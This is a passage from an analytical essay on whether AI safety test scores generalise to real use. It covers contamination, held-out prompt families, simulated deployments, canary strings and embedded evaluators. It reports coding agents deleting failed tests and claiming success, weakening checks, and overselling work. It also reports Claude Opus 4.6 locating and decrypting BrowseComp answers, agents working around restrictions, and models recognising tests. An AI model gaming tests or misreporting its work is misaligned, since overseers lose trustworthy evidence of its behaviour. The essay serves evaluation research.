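OpenAI had the Challenging Prompts throughout, so they are known prompts in the sense used here. Their results come closest to a direct comparison between a developer's own list and what happened after release.

For non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, the failure rate on the list fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4. In use it fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. The forecast from the list was 0.7, about a sixteenth of the real rate, while the simulation's forecast was 12.0. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the list but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 in use. On extremism, all four models had a perfect score on the list, so it couldn't show changes in the rate in use, which varied from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. This accounts for three of the six cases where the Challenging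 Prompts gave the wrong direction of change.

This pattern is consistent with a transductive shortcut but doesn't prove one. Williams and colleagues don't report whether OpenAI trained on these prompts or similar ones. The failure rates in use also changed for reasons unrelated to training. OpenAI changes system prompts while a model is in service, and for a typical category the failure rate varied more during one model's use than between successive models. Some scores on the list also went the other way. On violent content, failures on the list rose from 9.1% to 16.9% with GPT-5.4, while the rate in use rose only from 11.4 to 13.7.

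The list also makes every model look far worse than it is in real use, because it consists of hard cases. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content on 21% of the relevant prompts but in about 0.06% of real replies. A developer can use such a score to track progress on hard cases, but not to estimate how often users will encounter the problem.

### Old conversations against new ones

A forecast fails either because users have begun to send different things or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from when GPT-5.2 was in use and one from when GPT-5.4 was. Any difference between the two runs comes from the conversations, because the model and the simulated environment are the same.

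Most of the large errors came from the test setup. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT. If the test setup had matched real use perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

The conversations with GPT-5.2 came from users whose data OpenAI may use to improve its models, and they existed before GPT-5.4 was finished, so some of them could have been in GPT-5.4's training data, unlike the conversations from after GPT-5.4 came into use. If GPT-5.4 had learned a transductive shortcut, behaving well on the older conversations in particular, it would have failed much more often on the newer ones. A difference of at most about 2.5-fold is consistent with a modest effect in some categories, but rules out a very large one in ordinary chat.

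The older conversations were only a few weeks or months old. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. When a model gets a new tool, for instance, users make requests that no earlier conversation contains.

The simulation also rarely looks like a test. Another copy of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and classed as tests at least 98.9% of those from each kind of conventional test, against 5.4% of those from real conversations. On three measures of test recognition, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones. A good result in the simulation is therefore less likely to depend on the model suspecting a test, which was the main doubt about Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores.

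The method is weakest at detecting rare failures. OpenAI notes in its summary that the simulation represents only risks above a certain frequency in current traffic. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has roughly a one in ten chance of including at least one case.

### Conversations two to three years old

WildChat, the public collection from which Peng and colleagues took their harmless messages, contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Volunteers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat to test whether old conversations could still predict how new models behave. They had each of five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new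 final reply to about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, then compared the failure rates of these replies in 19 categories with those in real use.

For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the rate forecast from WildChat is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 110 per 100,000. The forecasts are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not much more. When Williams and colleagues used the same data to predict which of two models would fail more often, they were right 64% of the time.

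The forecasts were still better than Sheahan and Carroll had reason to expect, given the data. The volunteers knew that others would read their chats, about two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the same rate as in real use, although no model in the original conversations had done anything similar.

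The six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, claiming to have finished work and promising to carry on in the background, did much worse. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger there than in the other categories. That can't be the typical ratio, because six such categories out of 19 would push a plain average far above three. A few extreme misses probably account for most of the difference. It is still believable that errors were larger in those six, and a statistical measure that allows for small counts also showed them to be significantly larger.

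People ask chatbots for much the same things as they did in 2023, including much the same forbidden things, so old conversations represent a large part of today's. But work with agents hardly existed in 2023, so those conversations rarely involve a test suite whose output a model could misreport. A list of prompts drawn from them has almost no coverage of that failure, however long it is.

WildChat has been public for years and may well be in the training data of all five models. If the models had learned to behave well on those conversations specifically, their failure rates on WildChat would be far below their failure rates in real use. Sheahan and Carroll found that the two rates were close to proportional. For ordinary chat, this agrees with the comparison between GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4's, although differences could cancel out in the averages.

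Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of these models also had published Petri scores, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. As with the new ImageNet test, changing the inputs barely changed the order of the models. One explanation is that good behaviour in chat carries over to Petri's invented high-stakes scenarios. Another, which Sheahan and Carroll take seriously, is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults such as overconfidence and excessive compliance. In that case, we can learn little from the agreement about blackmail or sabotage.

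### Agents

An agent's work is harder to replay than a conversation. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each relying on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's programming agent. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. GPT-5.4 then compared real continuations with simulated ones and tried to pick out the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about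 what guessing would give.

A better judge might still find differences, because the researchers tuned the simulator against this one over several rounds. More importantly, they forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour in Codex but don't compare the forecasts with what it did after release. So for agents, the method is realistic by one measure, but its forecasts are unproven. OpenAI has nevertheless adopted it, and the Astra card has a section that forecasts misaligned behaviour in internal Codex use.

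Public records of agents at work are beginning to appear. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions for the research organisation Transluce, drawn from Transluce's own staff and a public collection called SWE-chat. A language model searched the sessions for agents that oversold their success or weakened the checks on their work without permission. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that the tests were converted.

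| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakening checks | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling success | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Both columns describe programming sessions from real use, examined in the same study, yet the rates differ by a factor of about 20 for overselling and even more for weakening checks. These differences are much larger than the error in ordinary chat, where forecasts based on conversations from 2023 were off by a factor of about three. The programming sessions involved different models, users and tasks, and these figures can't separate their effects. But the differences are a warning to any company that tests an agent on its own staff's work and expects its customers to see the same failure rate.

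### Worse in tests than in use

In a November 2026 comparison, Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models had lower success rates in tests than in real use, some of them substantially lower. They studied how agents on long tasks respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle, and compared the test results with comparable decisions agents had faced in real use. The reverse would be expected if developers trained on their tests, or if models behaved better when they noticed they were being tested.

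Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to what a model thinks the test is about. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. For example, an agent that finds a directory marked off limits may look for a way around the restriction if it thinks someone is measuring its persistence, but stop and ask when it is working for a real user and has no such belief.

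The experiment partly supports this explanation, since naming an objective, whether right or wrong, changed success rates, while only announcing a test did not. Beliefs about the objective may not explain the whole gap, though, because the link between wrong guesses and large gaps is a correlation across only six models. The test situations may also have been harder than the real ones. Two decisions can depend on the same distinction but differ in how tempting the wrong choice is, and people who write tests tend to make it tempting.

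This is compatible with peralice's experiment, in which adding one line sharply reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating, because that line announced a test and revealed much of its purpose.

A model that behaves worse in tests than in real use can still have a transductive shortcut. Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with use, but detecting a shortcut requires comparing known prompts with fresh ones. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of the scenarios its developer has used for a year, in 20% of new scenarios written in the same style, and in 5% of comparable situations at work. Like all six models in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, it does worse in tests than in use, but it also has a carry-over gap of 10 percentage points between old and new scenarios. A developer who saw only the 10% and 5% figures would think the test was strict and miss the gap.

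Some evidence suggests that work on known failures can improve an agent's behaviour in use. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and turned the observed failures into tests. It found that improving the model's performance on these tests led to safer behaviour when internal use resumed. OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and changed the model's training in other ways, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the tests. Tests derived from real incidents still have an advantage in coverage, because each is based on a situation that has come up in at least one real task.

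Test results can be compared with real use only for situations that occur often enough to measure. Agents encounter warnings and restrictions every day, so Hsu and Arnesen could compare their tests with real decisions. Blackmail dilemmas almost never arise in real use, and were also absent from Anthropic's pilot use of Sonnet 4.5, so a developer has to rely on fresh scenarios.

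## How to build a test that can reveal the shortcut

A fresh scenario reveals a transductive shortcut only if it lacks the feature the model learned to rely on. If the model learned exact wordings, any rewording will expose the shortcut. But if it learned what one company's honeypots look like, it may still behave well in new honeypots by the same writers. The test's builder has to guess what the model might have picked up and keep that out of training.

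### What to hold out

| Held out of training | Shortcut this would reveal | Shortcut this would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single prompts, chosen at random | Memorised wording | Anything a whole family shares, such as a template |
| Whole prompt families | A learned template, plot or type of attack | Habits of the people or model that wrote all the families |
| Authors | Cues from one team's style and assumptions | Cues from published scenarios that every author has read |
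| Languages | Refusals tied to words in the training language | A familiar plot that survives translation |
| Tool environments | Good behaviour tied to certain tools, file names or system messages | Memorised requests, if the new environment reuses them |
| Dates | Reliance on material specific to the period before the cut-off | Reliance on features that later prompts copy from earlier ones |

A random split, like Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's split of XSTest, is the weakest of these choices. Splitting by family is better, but someone has to decide what counts as a family, preferably before seeing any model's results. In doubtful cases it is safer to merge two families, because a missed merger puts prompts closely related to the test prompts into training, while an unnecessary one only makes the split a little less flexible.

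Prompts usually belong to several groups at once, such as those with the same author or the same template, and a developer can hold out some of these groups to find out what the model relied on. Suppose ten authors each write prompts from the same ten templates, which gives 100 combinations. If the developer holds out two authors and two templates, 64 combinations remain for training. Of the other 36, 16 pair a new author with a familiar template, 16 pair a familiar author with a new template, and four are new in both respects. If the failure rate rises only on new templates, the model probably relied on the templates. If it rises only with new authors, the model more likely relied on something in the writing.

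Holding out a language or a tool environment can also produce a gap unrelated to the shortcut, because the model may understand the language less well or the new tools may be harder to use. None of these splits prevents developers from reusing the held-out prompts and adjusting the model based on the results.

### Who keeps the test

If the training team holds the held-out prompts, a split by family can still show what the model learned in training, but not how much of the score comes from selection, because the same team chooses which candidate to release. A separate team inside the company can keep the prompts secret and return only a failure rate. This prevents both true transduction and training on the test prompts, and it limits adaptive reuse if the separate team also caps the number of candidates it will score. But the two teams read the same incident reports and papers, so they may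 write scenarios from the same families even if no prompt leaks.

An outside organisation is more likely to bring different assumptions, as the UK institute did when it wrote a new simulation for Astra. But its prompts don't stay entirely private, because running them on a developer's model normally means sending them to the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer to use them, but the outside organisation can't easily check, so a cautious tester would treat a set of prompts as possibly known after its first run.

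A private set can also protect a result from the developer's own mistakes. Anthropic first wrote that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. It later corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test set. The error did not invalidate the scores in the corrected system card, because they come from a semi-private set on which Anthropic did not train. However, those scores still only measure performance on puzzles of the same type, and a private set of safety prompts has the same limitation if its writers imitate the public ones.

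### Keeping test material out of training data

A canary string is a long random code that the makers of a test put into every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and discard any document that contains it. Testers can also ask a finished model to complete the code. If the model succeeds, it has almost certainly trained on a document containing the code, because the code is too long and random to guess.

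Canary strings protect against accidental copying, but only when developers look for them. The string is lost when someone pastes a prompt into a forum post, translates it or takes a screenshot. A model that can complete the string may not have seen the prompts, since people also quote canary strings when they write about contamination. Failure to complete it is even weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the prompts, because it may have seen a copy without the string.

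Developers can also search the training data for the test prompts themselves. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact language models for devices such as robots, describes a search for shared runs of words and for passages with similar meanings. The researchers then rescored their models on cleaned versions of the benchmarks, and most scores changed by no more than 2.5 points. That is reassuring for a capability benchmark, but a change of 2.5 points would be larger than the whole result on a safety test with a failure rate of 1%. Such a search may also miss a scenario that reuses an old plot with new details, and it has to include reinforcement learning environments.

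Outsiders can't search the training data, so they have to look for traces of contamination in what the model writes. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that contamination introduced at either of two training stages can be concealed. Finding no traces is therefore weak evidence that the model never saw the test.

A model can also learn about a test from papers, news stories and forum posts that describe it without quoting a single prompt. Some of these explain which behaviour counts as a failure. Developers can filter such descriptions out of pretraining data, which makes a model less likely to recognise a famous scenario. But these descriptions are hard to separate from other writing about AI safety, and a filter that removes too much leaves the model ignorant of a subject that users ask about. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from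 learning about tests later, as an early version of OpenAI's o3 seems to have done during capability training, and an agent with a search engine can look up whatever the filter removed.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 found the answers to BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The answers are public but encrypted. According to the news site The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 went through a list of known benchmarks to find out which one it was facing. It ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, then sent helper agents to search for BrowseComp and its encryption method.

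The decryption key was in public source code. The model wrote a program to decrypt the answers, but its web tool couldn't process the encrypted file. It looked for another copy, found one on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

The effect on the overall score was small. Anthropic later corrected the result for the multi-agent configuration after improved checks flagged 11 unintended solutions. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, eight of the answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 in that configuration, and only five of the answers were still correct on the rerun.

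The model found the answers during the test instead of learning them beforehand, so this was not a transductive shortcut, but it defeats the same safeguards. Encryption keeps answers away from web crawlers, but an agent that can find the key can still read them. In a safety test, the equivalent of the answers is a page that describes the scenario and the behaviour that counts as failure. Testers can block such pages, give the agent a saved copy of the web without them, and check the logs for searches about the test. Cutting off the web altogether is more secure but makes the situation look more artificial.

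An error of a quarter of a percentage point also matters more when failures are rare. If a safety test shows a failure rate of 0.5%, an error of that size is half the measured rate.

### Whether to train on known failures

When a held-out prompt reveals a failure, the developer has good reason to fix it, since users may otherwise come to harm. But once the developer trains the model on that prompt, the prompt no longer shows how the model handles unseen inputs. The development process itself creates pressure to use test results. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic writes that safety evaluations inform both whether a model is ready for release and what its next round of safety training should focus on.

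The case for fixing failures is strongest when they come from real use. OpenAI paused its long-running model because of failures that its existing tests had not captured (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Leaving the model unchanged to keep the measurement clean would have been hard to defend.

In the experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, however, training on scenarios close to the test nearly eliminated failures on that test without improving a broader measure. A developer who fixes failures this way may end up with a model that looks safer and no remaining test that could show that it isn't.

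The conflict is less severe when a failure has many variants. Suppose an agent deletes files it should have kept, and the developer writes 12 families of scenarios with the same temptation, then trains on eight and tests on the other four. If the failure rate drops by about the same amount in all 12, the fix has carried over, and holding back four families has done users very little harm. If it drops only in the eight used for training, the developer has found the shortcut before release. The developer can then train on the other four too, but has to write new families to test the result. Meanwhile, a filter or tighter permissions can protect users without changing the model.

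This works less well after a single strange incident, because all the variants depend on the developer's idea of what went wrong. If that idea is mistaken, the training and test families will share the mistake.

The developer also needs a rule for when to retire a prompt, because retiring only the prompts that models fail lowers the measured failure rate even if the model hasn't changed. If a model consistently fails the same 16 of 400 prompts and the developer moves those 16 into training data, the model's failure rate on the remaining 384 is zero even before retraining.

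A fixed schedule avoids this. The keeper of the test could release the oldest quarter of the prompts every three months, whatever the results, and add the same number of new ones. That limits how much the developer can adapt to any one prompt and keeps accidental leaks from building up. The test would still miss a shortcut that works on both the old and new prompts, for example because the same people wrote both. The released prompts can still be used as regression tests, with their scores kept separate.

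### Ruling out harder prompts

Even a well-designed fresh set may be harder than the known one. Testing a comparison model that never trained on the known prompts helps show whether worse behaviour on the fresh set comes from that difficulty or from the shortcut.

| Model | Failures on known prompts | Failures on fresh prompts | Carry-over gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the known prompts | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
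| Never trained on them | 6% | 9% | 3 points |

The trained model fails four times as often on fresh prompts as on known ones, a gap of 3 percentage points. The comparison model has the same gap, and in its case exposure can't be the cause. Harder fresh prompts are enough to explain both gaps. If the comparison model had failed on 6% of each set, the fresh prompts would have looked no harder, and the trained model's gap would have been evidence of a shortcut.

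The subtraction assumes that harder prompts add the same number of percentage points to both models' failure rates. If harder prompts instead multiply both models' failure rates by the same factor, the results suggest a shortcut more strongly. The trained model's failure rate is 83% below the comparison model's on known prompts but only 56% below it on fresh ones. An 83% reduction on fresh prompts would have brought the rate down to 1.5%, not 4%. Because the choice of scale can change the conclusion, the tester should choose the scale before seeing the results and distrust a conclusion that holds on only one scale.

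The best comparison model is a copy trained the same way, but with other safety prompts in place of the known ones. An earlier checkpoint takes less compute, but it may fail so often that the two scales give very different results. Another company's model may have been trained on the same public prompts.

An older model is also a poor comparison if developers chose the known prompts because it failed on them, as happens when they collect hard cases from use. It will do unusually badly on those prompts, so the gap between its results on known and unseen prompts will be too small, making the new model's gap look like a shortcut.

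Random assignment deals with differences in difficulty more directly. If the developer collects all the families first and randomly chooses which ones go into training, the training and held-out sets will be equally hard on average. This only works when both sets come from the same pool, so prompts from new authors, in new languages or from later dates still need a comparison model.

### How many prompts it takes

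Suppose each set contains 400 independent prompts, and the trained model fails on 4 known prompts and 16 fresh ones. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.01 × 0.99/400 + 0.04 × 0.96/400) = 1.1 percentage points.

The measured gap is 3 points, and going 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 5.2 points. The approximation is rough with so few failures, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

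Now suppose that both sets consist of 40 families of ten, and that results within a family have a correlation of 0.3. If a model fails on one prompt, it is then more likely to fail on that prompt's relatives, so each additional relative provides less information. The variance grows by a factor of

1 + (family size − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

The interval widens to about −1.1 to 7.1 points, which includes zero. Each set of 400 prompts is only as informative as 108 independent ones.

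Adding more prompts from the same families would help very little. With this correlation, a family of five prompts gives about as much information as 2.3 independent prompts, a family of ten about as much as 2.7, and a family of any size no more than 3.3. A developer who can use 400 prompts learns much more from one prompt in each of 400 families than from ten prompts in each of 40.

Comparing with a second model takes even more data. With 400 independent prompts in each set and the failure rates in the table, the difference between the two models' gaps is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −4.2 to 4.2 points if the two models' results are independent. The equal gaps don't rule out a shortcut of a few points. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 7,200 prompts per set. Somewhat fewer might be enough, because both models answer the same prompts and tend to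 fail on the same ones.

Even a perfect score leaves uncertainty about the failure rate. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent ones, so the 95% upper confidence limit after a perfect score on 300 is about 1%. If the 300 prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same family, the limit rises to nearly 4%. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent prompts with no failures.

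### What to report

According to Anthropic's guidance from November 2026, when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes that readers ask what an evaluation measured and which claims that supports. For instance, a model's success at spotting errors added to a published laboratory protocol isn't direct evidence that it can help with a failed experiment. Similarly, a low failure rate on known prompts is direct evidence only about those prompts.

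To limit contamination, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. It also says that reports should state the claim under test, the exact system, the number of attempts, how the evaluators looked for contamination and for the model's awareness of being tested, and how any problems affected the score. The estimated length of task that GPT-5.4 could handle fell from about 13 hours to 6 after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tasks.

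OpenAI's playbook covers tests of capabilities and safeguards but leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, where the shortcut is most worrying. One of its examples shows the difficulty. Apollo suggested to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its deployment, giving it a reason to underperform, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those runs, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control runs.

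In a December 2026 account of its own practice, OpenAI says it combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, deployment simulation, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests the model's alignment. A shortcut that raises the score on the fixed tests would not necessarily affect the other measurements. The combination could still miss a failure that is rare in use and unlike anything the auditors try.

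To let readers judge whether there is a shortcut, a developer would have to publish separate failure rates for known and fresh prompts, because an average hides any gap between them. The developer would also have to publish the number of prompt families, which shows how precise the rates are, and the number of candidates scored on each set, which indicates how much adaptive reuse there could have been. A comparison model's results would help readers tell whether the fresh prompts are harder. The report should also include wrongful refusals. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to measure failure both as harm and as excessive refusal.

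A useful summary could be short. It could report 4 failures on 400 known prompts and 16 on 400 fresh ones, with each set drawn from 40 families and tested with filters off. It could add that outside authors wrote the fresh set and that nobody had run it on an earlier candidate. Readers would still have to trust the developer on most of this.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators with employee-like access could check much of it. They could search the training data and reinforcement learning environments for material related to the test prompts, even if it shares no words with them. They could use internal records to find when each prompt was first used and how many candidate models the developer scored on it. They could also run a new test on checkpoints from before and after a stage of safety training, which would give them the comparison model that outsiders usually lack.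 None of this is possible through the public interface to a finished model.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that evaluators work inside companies continuously, have the same access as the developer's own staff doing similar assessments, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

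OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. One of their questions is whether training rewards models for undermining the mechanisms meant to align and control them. According to the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo's access includes selected checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results and records of changes made to training. Apollo could use this access to look for overlap between training and tests in the material OpenAI selects. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

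Transluce's task is the closest to the shortcut problem. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception. They may read selected tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, so they could compare the scenarios used to train a model with those later used to test it.

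Transluce says this access is not "employee-like". OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Evidence that a test resembled the training data would often be confidential because it would consist of both. The public might then learn only that redactions had affected the conclusions, while the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the unredacted version.
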